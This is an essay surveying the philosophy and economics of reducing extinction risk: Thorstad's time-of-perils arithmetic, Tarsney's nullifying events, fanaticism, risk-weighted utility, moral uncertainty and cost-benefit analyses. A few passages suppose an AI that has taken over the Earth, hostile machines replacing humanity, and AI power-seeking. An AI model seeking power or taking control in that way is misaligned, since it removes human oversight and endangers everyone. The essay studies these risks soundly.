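Halving this century's risk does far more good if later centuries are much safer. Suppose the risk is 20% this century but 0.01% in every century after it. Getting through this century is then worth 10,000v, and halving the risk adds 0.1 × 10,000v = 1,000v. That is 2,000 times as much as it would add if the 20% risk continued.

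So people who warn of high extinction risk may be weakening their own case. If they expect the danger to last, a higher estimate of the risk doesn't raise the value of cutting it by a given fraction, and it lowers the value of cutting it by a given number of percentage points. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5v if the lasting risk is 0.2%, but only 0.005v if it is 20%. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) makes a related argument about societies that care about their descendants. People who may die early can still provide for their children, but extinction would kill the children too. Greater danger therefore gives such a society less reason to invest in the distant future, including in its own survival.

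### Growth and lasting protection

Later centuries might be worth more than this one, because more people would be alive or their lives would be better. Thorstad's formulas give these values for halving this century's risk:

| Value of the nth century | Lasting risk of 20% | Lasting risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| v | 0.5v | 0.5v |
| n × v | 2.5v | 250v |
| n² × v | 22.5v | 250,000v |
| n³ × v | 300v | 370 million v |

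Growth raises the value of reducing risk in every case, but far more when the risk is low. The last row fits a civilization that spreads through space in all directions at a constant speed. The 300v gained there from halving the risk is large, but it requires the second century to be worth eight times as much as the first, and the third 27 times as much. If settlement started a few thousand years from now, humanity would probably not survive until then at a risk of 20% per century.

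The sum could be infinite if the value of each century grew exponentially. With a 20% risk per century, each century would need to be worth at least 25% more than the one before, forever. Thorstad finds this implausible, since even 2.1% economic growth a year would bring income per person above 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries.

People might also found institutions that keep reducing the risk after they die. If they could halve the risk in every century, from 20% to 10%, the value of the future would rise from 4v to 9v. This gain of 5v is ten times the gain from halving the risk in one century, but it is still only five centuries' worth of value. Cutting the risk by 90% in every century would add 45v.

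### Correcting the large estimates

Bostrom calculated that cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe by one in 100 million is worth 100 million lives. Thorstad objects that the calculation uses cumulative risk, the chance that humanity goes extinct at some point in the next billion years. For humanity to have even one chance in 100 million of lasting that long, the risk would have to be about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than the 20% that some people estimate for this century. No generation can keep the risk that low for a billion years on its own. If the risk were 10% in one century, humanity would need about 100,000 centuries with no risk at all to bring the average down to one in a million.

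If the cut applies only to this century and a 20% risk per century continues afterward, Bostrom's figure becomes much smaller. With his billion people per century, getting through this one adds 5 billion expected lives, so the cut is worth 50 lives. If the continuing risk is 0.1% per century, the cut is worth 10,000 lives. Bostrom's arithmetic is correct for someone who raises the chance of reaching the billion-year future, but it doesn't measure how hard that is to do.

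Thorstad next corrects for background risk, the dangers that remain after someone reduces one of them. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefit of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1% of its current level. They assumed that, without extinction, 10 billion people would live on Earth for a million years. On one of their three estimates of the risk, the spending would buy a year of life for $18 to $50. Adding a total extinction risk of 20% per century raises the cost to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending also reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. With a background risk of 1%, that last range falls to between $1,800 and $5,000. Good global health programmes cost about $100 per year of life.

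Background risk also shrinks the estimates of how many people will ever live. If the risk is 20% per century, Bostrom's 10^16 future lives become 4 billion, and Newberry's 10^36 for the Milky Way become 4 × 10^25. The second number is still enormous because Thorstad generously assumes that the galaxy's population is spread evenly over time, as if people already filled it. At that risk, humanity has about one chance in five billion of lasting 100 centuries.

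His third correction, for low birth rates and slow settlement, reduces these totals further. But he assumes throughout that the risk is permanent. Someone who expects it to pass can accept nearly all his criticism of others' calculations and still reach a very large total.

### How long the danger would have to last

The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilization passes through a "time of perils" after it invents the means to destroy itself and before it learns to control them. On the time-of-perils hypothesis, extinction risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. *High risk, low reward* contains a formula for what this adds. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries, including this one, a fractional cut of f in this century's risk is worth

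fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × S,

where S is the value of a future that starts in safety. The first term is never more than v, so nearly all the potential value is in the second. For a risk of 20% during the dangerous period, halving this century's risk is worth:

| Length of the dangerous period | 1% risk afterwards | 0.1% afterwards | 0.01% afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 10v | 100v | 1,000v |
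| 5 centuries | 4.4v | 41v | 410v |
| 10 centuries | 1.8v | 14v | 135v |
| 20 centuries | 0.6v | 1.9v | 15v |
| 50 centuries | 0.5v | 0.5v | 0.5v |

Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has the same chance on every day of a year. If both could expect long, happy lives afterwards, the first should do a great deal to stay alive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, its chance of surviving 50 centuries is about one in 70,000.

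If the danger is brief, the pessimists are right that higher risk makes reducing it more valuable. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record, put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% and subject experts put it at 6%. If the risk falls to 0.01% after this century, halving a 1% risk this century is worth 50v and halving a 6% risk is worth 300v.

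### Will humanity become safer?

If the pessimists are right about this century, the risk must already have risen. Humans have survived for about 3,000 centuries, which would have been practically impossible at a 20% risk per century. Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, and the risk from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes at one in 10,000. He therefore sees almost all the risk as man-made. If people learned to control the man-made risk, roughly the 0.01% used in the examples would remain.

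Ord thinks they might. Following Sagan, he blames a lack of wisdom rather than an excess of technology, and he compares humanity to a young person who could still acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Because these virtues would belong to humanity as a whole, better institutions could strengthen them even if individuals stayed much the same.

Thorstad asks why this should happen soon and how it would reduce the risk by so much. If unity led a country with 5% of the world's people to act for everyone, it would have at most 20 times as many people to protect, whereas cutting the risk from 20% to 0.01% means dividing it by 2,000. More patient governments would help too, though voters might reject a government much more patient than they are. But his factor of 20 measures how much more a country would care, and safety need not improve in proportion. For example, a treaty that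 eliminated a type of weapon could remove most of the risk from it at once.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare, while they have more to lose by dying. A society that spends its resources optimally will therefore shift them from consumption to safety. In his model, risk rises with total consumption and falls with the output of a separate safety sector. Under a range of assumptions, the risk rises for a while and then falls exponentially towards zero, leaving humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

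Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he doubts that it fits the dangers pessimists fear most. Engineered pandemics and hostile AI would come from new technology, whereas climate change is driven by consumption. Safety research can also be dangerous, because a system that can push asteroids away from the Earth could push them towards it. Societies also rarely spend optimally on safety, because each country would like the others to pay. This last objection seems the hardest to answer, since pessimists themselves complain that the world spends far too little on preventing extinction.

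Settling other planets would protect people from an asteroid strike on Earth, but this reduces total risk very little if natural risk is only one in 10,000. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against an AI that had taken over the Earth, and he suspects that someone could carry a pathogen to them. Colonies many light-years apart would have years of warning, but humanity would have to survive for millennia to build them.

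The danger could also pass without any great improvement in human wisdom if most of this century's risk comes from a single transition, such as building the first machines more capable than people. Unlike the risk of nuclear war, which continues for as long as countries keep nuclear weapons, the risk from such a transition may end once the transition is over. But other dangerous inventions may follow. Tarsney notes in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that the risks that worry us most today were mostly unimaginable a century ago.

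*High risk, low reward* leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could end the danger, for instance by putting civilization under the control of one body able to manage every risk. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill says it is fairly likely, though he is not very confident, that people now alive will see developments of this sort that could fix humanity's course for an extremely long time, including institutions enforced by AI and the widespread settlement of space. But a permanent order could make extinction very unlikely and still keep the future far worse than the best feasible one.

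More recently, Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes a leading argument that AI would seek enough power to cause an existential catastrophe. If he is right, this century is less dangerous than many pessimists believe. By his earlier reasoning, cutting a lasting risk by a given fraction would be no less valuable, but the case for urgent action in a brief time of perils would be weaker.

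### When the effects wash out

Tarsney asks how long the effects of an action now could last. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes would provide about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, each equal to a year in full health. Work against extinction would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years.

To estimate how much a million dollars would raise humanity's chance of survival, Tarsney supposes that if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years, they could raise it by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 in 100 trillion. He deliberately uses an estimate he considers far too pessimistic.

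The benefit then lasts until something cancels it. Humanity might die out later, and then having survived the first thousand years would no longer matter. Or, if humanity had died out early, another civilization might eventually have taken its place. Tarsney calls both kinds of event "exogenous nullifying events". If they happen at a rate of r per year, the chance that the benefit remains after t years is e^(−rt).

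He considers one future in which people stay on Earth and another in which they settle space in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million people around each star. The table shows how many times as much good the work against extinction does as the health programmes:

| Nullifying events per year | People settle space | People stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
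| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.01 |

If people settle space, work against extinction is the better option when r is below 0.000135 per year, or about 1.3% per century. If they stay on Earth, r must be below about 0.000000012 per year, or roughly one in 800,000 per century. This second threshold is very hard to meet, but it depends heavily on Tarsney's pessimism about how much the money would improve the chance of survival. If $1 million bought a one-in-10-billion increase in that chance, and the Solar System came to hold 100 times as much welfare as Earth does now, the threshold would be 0.6% per year.

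In the middle of the table, cutting r to a tenth makes the space-settling future about 10,000 times as valuable, because the settled volume grows with the cube of time and the benefit also lasts ten times as long. Since the value depends so steeply on r, Thorstad's 8,000-fold correction for slow settlement lowers the threshold for r only about ninefold, from 1.34% to 0.145% per century.

The effects don't have to last for billions of years to matter enormously. If r is one in 100,000 per year, 99% of the value comes within about a million years. Tarsney also suspects that r is higher for attempts to improve values or institutions than for preventing extinction, because later people can undo a reform or might have made it anyway. If so, improving the future has less of an advantage over preventing extinction than it seemed to have.

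### A small chance of lasting safety

Nobody knows the right value of r, and Tarsney shows that this uncertainty favours work against extinction. Suppose someone thinks humanity has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of settling space and, if it does, only a 1 in 1,000 chance that r will be as low as one in a million per year. The combined probability is one in a million, which is enough to make the work 47 times as valuable as the health programmes.

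The same reasoning applies to the time of perils hypothesis. Someone who is 99% sure that the 20% risk will last, but thinks there is a 1% chance it will fall to 0.01% after this century, should value halving the risk now at about 10.5v instead of 0.5v. Thorstad's objections may justify giving the hypothesis a low probability, but they fall far short of justifying zero.

Thorstad accepts that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils gives astronomical values on many assumptions. Much depends on how large the safe future could be. If it meant ten million safe centuries on Earth, a one-in-a-million chance of it would add only 1v to the value of halving this century's risk, where v is 10 billion lives. If it held Newberry's 10^36 lives, the addition would be about 10^19 v. Thorstad's strategy is to lower the estimate by a few orders of magnitude with each of several objections,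 not to defeat the case with any one of them. His doubts about the time of perils are nearly enough to answer the Earth-only figure, but to answer the galactic one he would also have to rely heavily on his other objections or on a different way of treating tiny probabilities.

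## Choosing under long odds and moral doubt

If we multiply value by probability, even a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous future can outweigh everything else. Some philosophers think we should ignore chances that small, and others would give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Anyone unsure which moral theory is right also has to decide how to weigh one theory against another.

### Tiny chances of vast value

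Suppose you can spend $2,000 on bednets, which would certainly save one life, or on research into running conscious minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the distant future. The research will almost certainly fail, but success could lead to infinitely many blissful lives. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) points out that expected value favours the research even if your donation has only a 1 in 10^100 chance of making the difference.

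Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it implies that, for any sure gain and any probability above zero, having that probability of a large enough finite gain is better than having the sure gain. The total view combined with expected value is fanatical because an outcome can always contain more good lives. According to a forum post summarizing Wilkinson's Global Priorities Institute paper, Greaves and MacAskill consider objections to fanaticism among the strongest arguments against strong longtermism.

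Fanaticism is harder to avoid than it looks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999. He keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks like an excellent deal. But after 50,000 of them, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, so you will almost certainly die that night.

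A theory that approves of the whole series is fanatical, or "reckless" in Beckstead and Thomas's terms. A theory that rejects one of the swaps is "timid", meaning that at some point no increase in the prize can make up for a tiny fall in its probability. The only alternative is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

### The price of avoiding fanaticism

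One timid approach puts a ceiling on how much value an outcome can have. Mogensen notes that orthodox decision theory gives this some support, because its usual axioms, extended to gambles with infinitely many outcomes, rule out unlimited utility. But with a ceiling, the importance of what we do depends on how good the rest of the universe is. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians have good records of an equally happy past but can't rule out a conspiracy theory on which the past was horrific. People there must choose between an option that benefits everyone alive if the records are right and one that benefits only a few if the conspiracy theory is true. The second option can be better, so the ceiling doesn't stop long shots from deciding what to do. Only a world with a bad past would be far enough below the ceiling for the benefit to matter much.

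Another approach ignores outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. If the threshold is one in a million, saving one life with a probability just above it matters more than saving a billion lives with a probability just below it.

Wilkinson argues that everyone who rejects fanaticism faces a similar problem. Suppose that saving one life for certain is at least as good as a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of lives. If the gamble would still beat some smaller sure gain, then multiplying the gamble's payoff and that smaller gain by the same factor can reverse their ranking, although only the scale has changed. If the gamble would not beat any sure gain, however small, then somewhere between one in a million and certainty there must be two almost identical probabilities such that no gain at the lower one, however large, is better than a trivial gain at the higher one.

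Fanaticism has its own problems. Suppose a gamble offers a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on forever. Its expected value is infinite, so it is better than any prize you could win. Whatever you won, you would want to trade it for another go, and you would know this before you played. Fanatics should also prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good that is certain. Beckstead and Thomas describe descendants who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible, yet spend nearly everything on looking for it instead of building a utopia. In practice, a fanatic might still want humanity to survive, since a flourishing civilization would be well placed to find infinite goods if there are any, though it might also be well placed to create infinite suffering.

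Beckstead and Thomas find every solution unpalatable. Wilkinson accepts fanaticism and distrusts the intuition against it because people are bad at judging small probabilities. He cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. If people treat those two probabilities alike, their intuitions about a probability of 1 in 10^100 may also be unreliable.

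### Are the chances really tiny?

In the puzzle called Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises you an astronomical reward for your wallet. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023) proposes a "many muggers" reply, like the objection to Pascal's Wager that there might be many gods with conflicting demands. If keeping the wallet is about as likely to bring a vast reward as handing it over, the stranger's promise gives you no reason to pay. This reply has less force against work to prevent extinction. We have ordinary evidence that pandemics kill people and that preparation saves some of them, and no equally good reason to expect preparation to wipe us out.

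Extinction is not a remote possibility if estimates of 1% or more for this century are right, but one person can change the risk only by a tiny amount. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety, $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, so $100 lowers it by one in a trillion. Suppose ten million people could each give $100, but all ignore chances below one in a billion. None will give, and together they will pass up a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Wilkinson similarly observes that how well the world goes depends on countless choices by different people, so actions that are each unlikely to succeed can still do good if enough people take them.

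The effect of ignoring small probabilities depends on what the threshold applies to. If we ignore small changes in probability, most individual efforts to prevent extinction count for nothing. But if we ignore only outcomes that are unlikely overall, survival stays in the calculation, and so does every small increase in its probability. The philosopher Petra Kosonen argues in a Global Priorities Institute working paper that longtermism can withstand discounting small probabilities.

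But a threshold on outcomes could still remove the largest numbers. A threshold of 1 in 100,000 would exclude Tarsney's one-in-a-million chance of a safe, settled galaxy. For someone who expects a 20% risk of extinction in every century, it would also exclude any future longer than about 50 centuries.

### Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

A utilitarian can accept the total view and still dislike taking risks with the future. Suppose extinction is worth 0, and survival has a 90% chance of going as well as in the running example, worth +8 trillion units, and a 10% chance of going terribly, worth −40 trillion. The expected value of survival, in trillions of units, is 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 40 = +3.2.

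The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a different rule, risk-weighted expected utility theory. It starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious person might use the square of the probability. The worst outcome here is −40, and there is a 90% chance of doing 48 better, so survival is worth

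−40 + 0.9² × 48 = −40 + 38.88 = −1.12.

Survival is now worse than extinction, although the outcomes and probabilities are the same. Squaring probabilities is quite cautious. A birdwatcher who did so would rather be sure of seeing 26 new species than have a 50% chance of seeing 100 and otherwise see none. With an exponent of 1, the rule is just expected value, and in this case the ranking reverses at an exponent of about 1.73.

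Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that even moderate caution could lead a utilitarian to favour a peaceful, painless end to humanity. He considers four possible futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy life. The two long futures at the extremes each last a billion years, with 10 billion people alive at a time. The last column shows the weight that each future gets with an exponent of 1.5:

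| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Cutting the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 is worth about a billion happy years in expected value. But the risk adjustment greatly reduces the weight of the happy future and raises the weight of the miserable one by half. The miserable future is a hundred times less likely than the happy one but gets nearly five times as much weight. Pettigrew concludes that a utilitarian this cautious should give money to a charity that makes extinction more likely.

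Pettigrew then argues that even utilitarians who don't mind risk should do the same. He imagines the leader of eight climbers, all on one rope, who reaches a dangerous stretch and has no time to consult the others. Three would want to turn back and five would want to go on. He thinks she should turn back, because anyone making a choice that could seriously harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are averse to risk, and future people probably will be too, so anyone choosing on their behalf should be cautious.

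### Ways of resisting Pettigrew's conclusion

Pettigrew considers whether different values would change the result. Counting animals or artificial minds does not change it, because this raises the stakes in the miserable future as well as the happy one. Counting art and science as good in themselves has more effect, since the miserable future contains nothing equally bad. But to change the result, they would have to make the happy future between two and three times as valuable with an exponent of 1.5, and more than eight times as valuable with an exponent of 1.6.

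Changing the probability of extinction does not affect the result. Spending some of the money on improving the future can reverse it, but the more cautious the donor, the larger the improvement has to be.

Another objection is that risk weighting can require a choice that goes against everyone's preferences. In Pettigrew's example, Ann is neutral about risk and Bob is slightly averse to it. One option gives Ann a coin toss between 12 and −8 and leaves Bob at 0. The other gives Bob the same coin toss and leaves Ann at 1. Both prefer the first option, but the second produces one more unit in total however the coin lands. A utilitarian who maximizes expected total welfare would also overrule them, so the problem is not specific to risk weighting.

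Pettigrew's result also depends on a miserable future that has a one in 10 million chance of happening. Someone who ignored outcomes less likely than one in a million would disregard that future, still count the happy one, and favour survival. Ignoring such unlikely outcomes would not change the result in the simpler case, where the bad outcome has a 10% chance.

Pettigrew is undecided about what to conclude. He doesn't want readers to redirect their donations, and he expects many to treat the argument as a reason to reject its utilitarian premises.

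Mogensen disputes both of Pettigrew's arguments. The argument from other people's caution requires a value for the gamble from each person's point of view. This value is undefined for people who will exist only if humanity survives, because they have no level of welfare if it dies out. He also thinks that deferring to people's attitudes to risk is a way of respecting them and does not affect which outcome is better.

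He objects to the other argument because he thinks extinction is risky too. Hostile machines might replace us, and their values are harder to predict than our own. Even if nothing replaced us, we are unsure how much happiness and suffering the rest of the universe contains. That uncertainty makes no difference to someone who goes by expected value, but it can change a cautious person's choice.

In the simple case, suppose that welfare elsewhere totals −100, 0 or +100, with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%, whatever happens to us. If we square probabilities as before, extinction scores −32 and survival about −30.7. Survival is now better because the worst overall outcomes depend mostly on the rest of the universe, so a bad human future makes less difference to them. When Mogensen adds a 20% chance of vast happiness elsewhere and a 20% chance of vast suffering to Pettigrew's model, survival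 is better for whole-number exponents up to 21.

This preserves the case for survival only by making survival's value depend on distant aliens, a problem much like the one with a ceiling on value. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt risk weighting. Beckstead and Thomas point out that risk weighting doesn't eliminate fanaticism either. Squaring turns one chance in a trillion into a weight of 10^−24, but a large enough payoff can still make up for that.

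### Doubt about which moral theory is right

One way to handle moral doubt is to treat it like any other uncertainty, by multiplying the value of an option on each theory by your confidence in the theory and adding up the results. Greaves and Ord found that, as populations grow, this method's recommendations increasingly match those of the total and critical-level rules. Mogensen explains that this happens because adding one person changes the total by the same amount however many people there are, but changes the average less as the population grows.

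In the running example, survival adds 8,000 billion units on the total view and lowers the average by about 1.8. Suppose you are 99% confident in the average rule and 1% confident in the total view, and you count one point of average welfare as 10 billion units of total welfare. Weighted by your confidence, the total view contributes +80 billion and the average rule about −18 billion, so survival is the better choice. With ten times as many people, the total view would contribute +800 billion, while the average rule's contribution would stay at about −18 billion.

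The exchange rate of 10 billion was arbitrary. Greaves and Ord's result holds for any exchange rate, but only if the rate stays the same as the population grows. It is natural to let the rate vary, because raising everyone's welfare by one point seems equally good on either theory. With 100 billion past and present people, a point of average welfare would then equal 100 billion units. The average rule would contribute −180 billion, so you should favour extinction. With ten times as many people, both contributions grow tenfold, so the total view never outweighs the average rule.

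MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord propose rescaling theories that have no common unit so that each has equal influence. Their preferred version uses only the options available at the time. If there are just two options, the stakes are the same on every theory. The average rule would then win in this example because you are 99% confident in it.

### When suffering dominates

The reasoning that gives the total view so much influence can do the same for suffering-focused views. Suppose you are unsure whether suffering counts the same as happiness or 100 times as much. On the second view, the later lives in the running example are worth 9,900 − 190,000 = −180,100 billion units. By this reasoning, you should favour extinction if you are more than about 4% confident in the second view.

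But this assumes that the two views agree about the value of happiness and disagree about suffering. They might instead agree about suffering, with the second view counting happiness for only a hundredth as much. The later lives would then be worth 99 − 1,900 = −1,801 billion units on the second view, and you would have to be about 82% confident in it to favour extinction. Only the unit that the two views share has changed. As long as nobody can say which unit is right, this method cannot show whether moral doubt favours survival or extinction.

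If a theory implies that no number of good lives could make up for one terrible life, even slight confidence in it may be enough to determine your choice. Beckstead and Thomas prove a related result. Suppose that every theory you take seriously ranks gambles by expected utility, that your own preferences do too, and that you never go against a ranking on which all those theories agree. If even one of the theories is fanatical, you must be fanatical as well, however little confidence you have in it.

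An alternative, "My Favourite Theory", is to follow whichever theory you find most likely and ignore the rest. This stops unlikely theories from determining your choice. But someone who is 34% confident in the total view, and 33% confident in each of two theories that favour extinction, would act the same as someone certain of the total view.

Mogensen argues that doubt also tends to make the expected-value method more pessimistic, because the plausible theories are lopsided. Inequality is bad on some and neutral on others, but he knows of none on which it is good. Similarly, a critical level may be zero or positive but is hardly ever negative. In the running example, someone 10% confident in the total view and 90% confident in a critical level of 9 would in effect have a critical level of 8.1, so survival would be slightly bad because the later people's average welfare is only 8. Confidence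 in the average rule might offset this if wild animals have had bad lives, but the size of the offset again depends on how we compare the theories.

Doubt about how to handle risk is lopsided too. Buchak thinks we must be very cautious when choosing for future people, but Mogensen knows of nobody who thinks we must be reckless. Giving some weight to both her view and expected value therefore makes us somewhat cautious. In the case with a 90% chance of +8 and a 10% chance of −40, anyone less than about 74% confident that we should square the probabilities would still count survival as better. If caution is only optional, Mogensen suggests that we can follow expected value, since both theories then permit it.

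## Comparing extinction risk with lives that exist now

Someone who gives no weight to future generations still has a strong reason to prevent extinction, because it would kill everyone now alive. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) notes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that cutting the chance that AI kills us all by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation. In the running example, cutting extinction risk by the same amount is worth 32 million units to people now alive, and another 8 billion if later people count.

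Even the smaller figure may justify a great deal of spending. But if only present people matter, it can also make sense to accept a large risk of extinction in return for much longer lives.

### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Governments routinely put a price on saving lives. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation uses figures from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

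Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. It would pay for prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens and research on AI safety, among other things. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe, meaning one that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then work out the benefit to Americans:

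1. Fewer than 9 billion people will be alive, so each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9.
2. The programme therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 lives in a population of 330 million.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit comes after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

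About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, and their share alone is worth $517 billion.

The least certain number is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley think that, across a huge set of possible worlds that fit what we know about our own, the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every 1,000. Its benefits would still cover its cost if the reduction were only 0.062 points. They consider 0.5 points more realistic. With that reduction, and less cautious assumptions about the value of lives and the discount rate, the benefit would be over 20 times the cost.

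But their starting point is a 1.85% risk of catastrophe per decade, which they derive mostly from Ord's estimates. Cutting that risk by 0.1 percentage points would remove about a twentieth of it, but if the true risk were a tenth as large, the programme would have to remove more than half of it to achieve the same cut. The case for the pandemic measures doesn't depend on such forecasts. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost.

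In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion about AI alone. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that is roughly 5% of GDP a year. Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which the extinction risk varied between 0 and 2% and the spending could achieve little. When only present people were counted, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, though it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was too small or spending reduced it too little. Modest concern for future generations raised the average to 18.4%.

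### Where it stops short of longtermism

Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should ask governments for nothing stronger than a policy based on cost-benefit analysis. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would have to demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not keep it in office. It might raise taxes sharply, cut pensions and medical care, and pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies.

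They also argue that the weaker policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because it would already fund most of the best measures and each further measure would then achieve less. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research that halves the first chance would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but by only 0.25 if better monitoring had already halved the second.

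Even so, "almost as much" could leave out a great deal of value on the total view. A stronger policy that removed another 0.01 percentage points of risk would save a trillion expected lives on Bostrom's Earth-only estimate of 10^16 lives. Shulman and Thornley's case for the weaker policy therefore depends more on what voters will accept, and on respect for their preferences, than on the size of the remaining benefit.

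The two policies differ most over refuges, well-equipped shelters from which a few survivors could rebuild civilization. Refuges would save hardly anyone now alive, so they do badly in a calculation that counts only present people's safety. But citizens may be willing to pay for them on moral grounds, and Shulman and Thornley would count that willingness as a benefit. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Longtermists could try to persuade people to give more. In one survey, the share of people who thought extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23% to 50% when researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences.

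### Is preventing extinction still the best buy?

A private donor can go further than a government in counting future lives. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) accept for the sake of argument that a donor should add up all good lives, present and future, but they still doubt that preventing extinction is the best use of the money.

Their model begins with policymakers who care only about people now alive and divide a fixed budget among many risks. Each extra dollar spent on a risk lowers it by less than the dollar before. They keep moving money to the risks where an extra dollar saves the most people now alive, until it would save the same number whichever risk it went to.

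Suppose an extra million dollars would then lower the probability of extinction by one in a billion, which saves 8 expected lives. An extra million spent against a disaster that would kill half of humanity must also save 8, so it lowers that disaster's probability by two in a billion. The donor can therefore buy twice as much protection against the smaller disaster, and the better choice depends on how much of the future the smaller disaster would destroy. In general, the value of the donor's dollar is proportional to

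share of present and future lives lost ÷ share of current lives lost.

Alexandrie and Eden call this the long-term value ratio. For extinction it is 1, since everyone now alive dies and the whole future is lost. For the disaster that kills half of humanity, it depends on what happens to the population afterwards:

| Population after the disaster | Long-run loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers fully and soon | close to 0 | close to 0 |
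| Stays half as large as it would have been | 50% | 1 |
| Falls further behind, for example by 60% | 60% | 1.2 |

Parfit's argument depends on something like the first row. In a model that follows Thomas Malthus, natural resources limit the population, so the survivors have more land each, can afford more children, and the population eventually recovers. If social norms determine family size instead, the survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway, and the second row is correct.

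In a third model, by the economists Gary Becker and Robert Barro, survivors are richer and can afford more children, but their wages are also higher, so they give up more income when they spend time raising children. With standard values, the population partly recovers if the disaster kills less than about 13% of people and falls further behind if it kills more. Alexandrie and Eden take this only as a sign that some disasters could have a ratio above 1.

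Their more general argument concerds disasters that destroy buildings and machines as well as people. If a nuclear war killed half the population and destroyed half the capital, wages and wealth per person would stay the same, so the survivors would have no economic reason to have larger families. Alexandrie adds that if the war also ruined half of the natural resources, none of the three models would lead us to expect a recovery.

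The same reasoning applies to adding people. Bednets save a life for about $5,000, and giving the person saved an average share of the world's capital costs another $40,000, so $100 buys 0.0022 of a life with its share of capital. If that raises the population by the same proportion forever, and there are 10^24 lives to come, the $100 adds 275 billion lives. This is over 1,000 times Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for pandemic work and about a quarter of their estimate for AI safety. Alexandrie and Eden offer the calculation as an illustration and warn against taking it literally.

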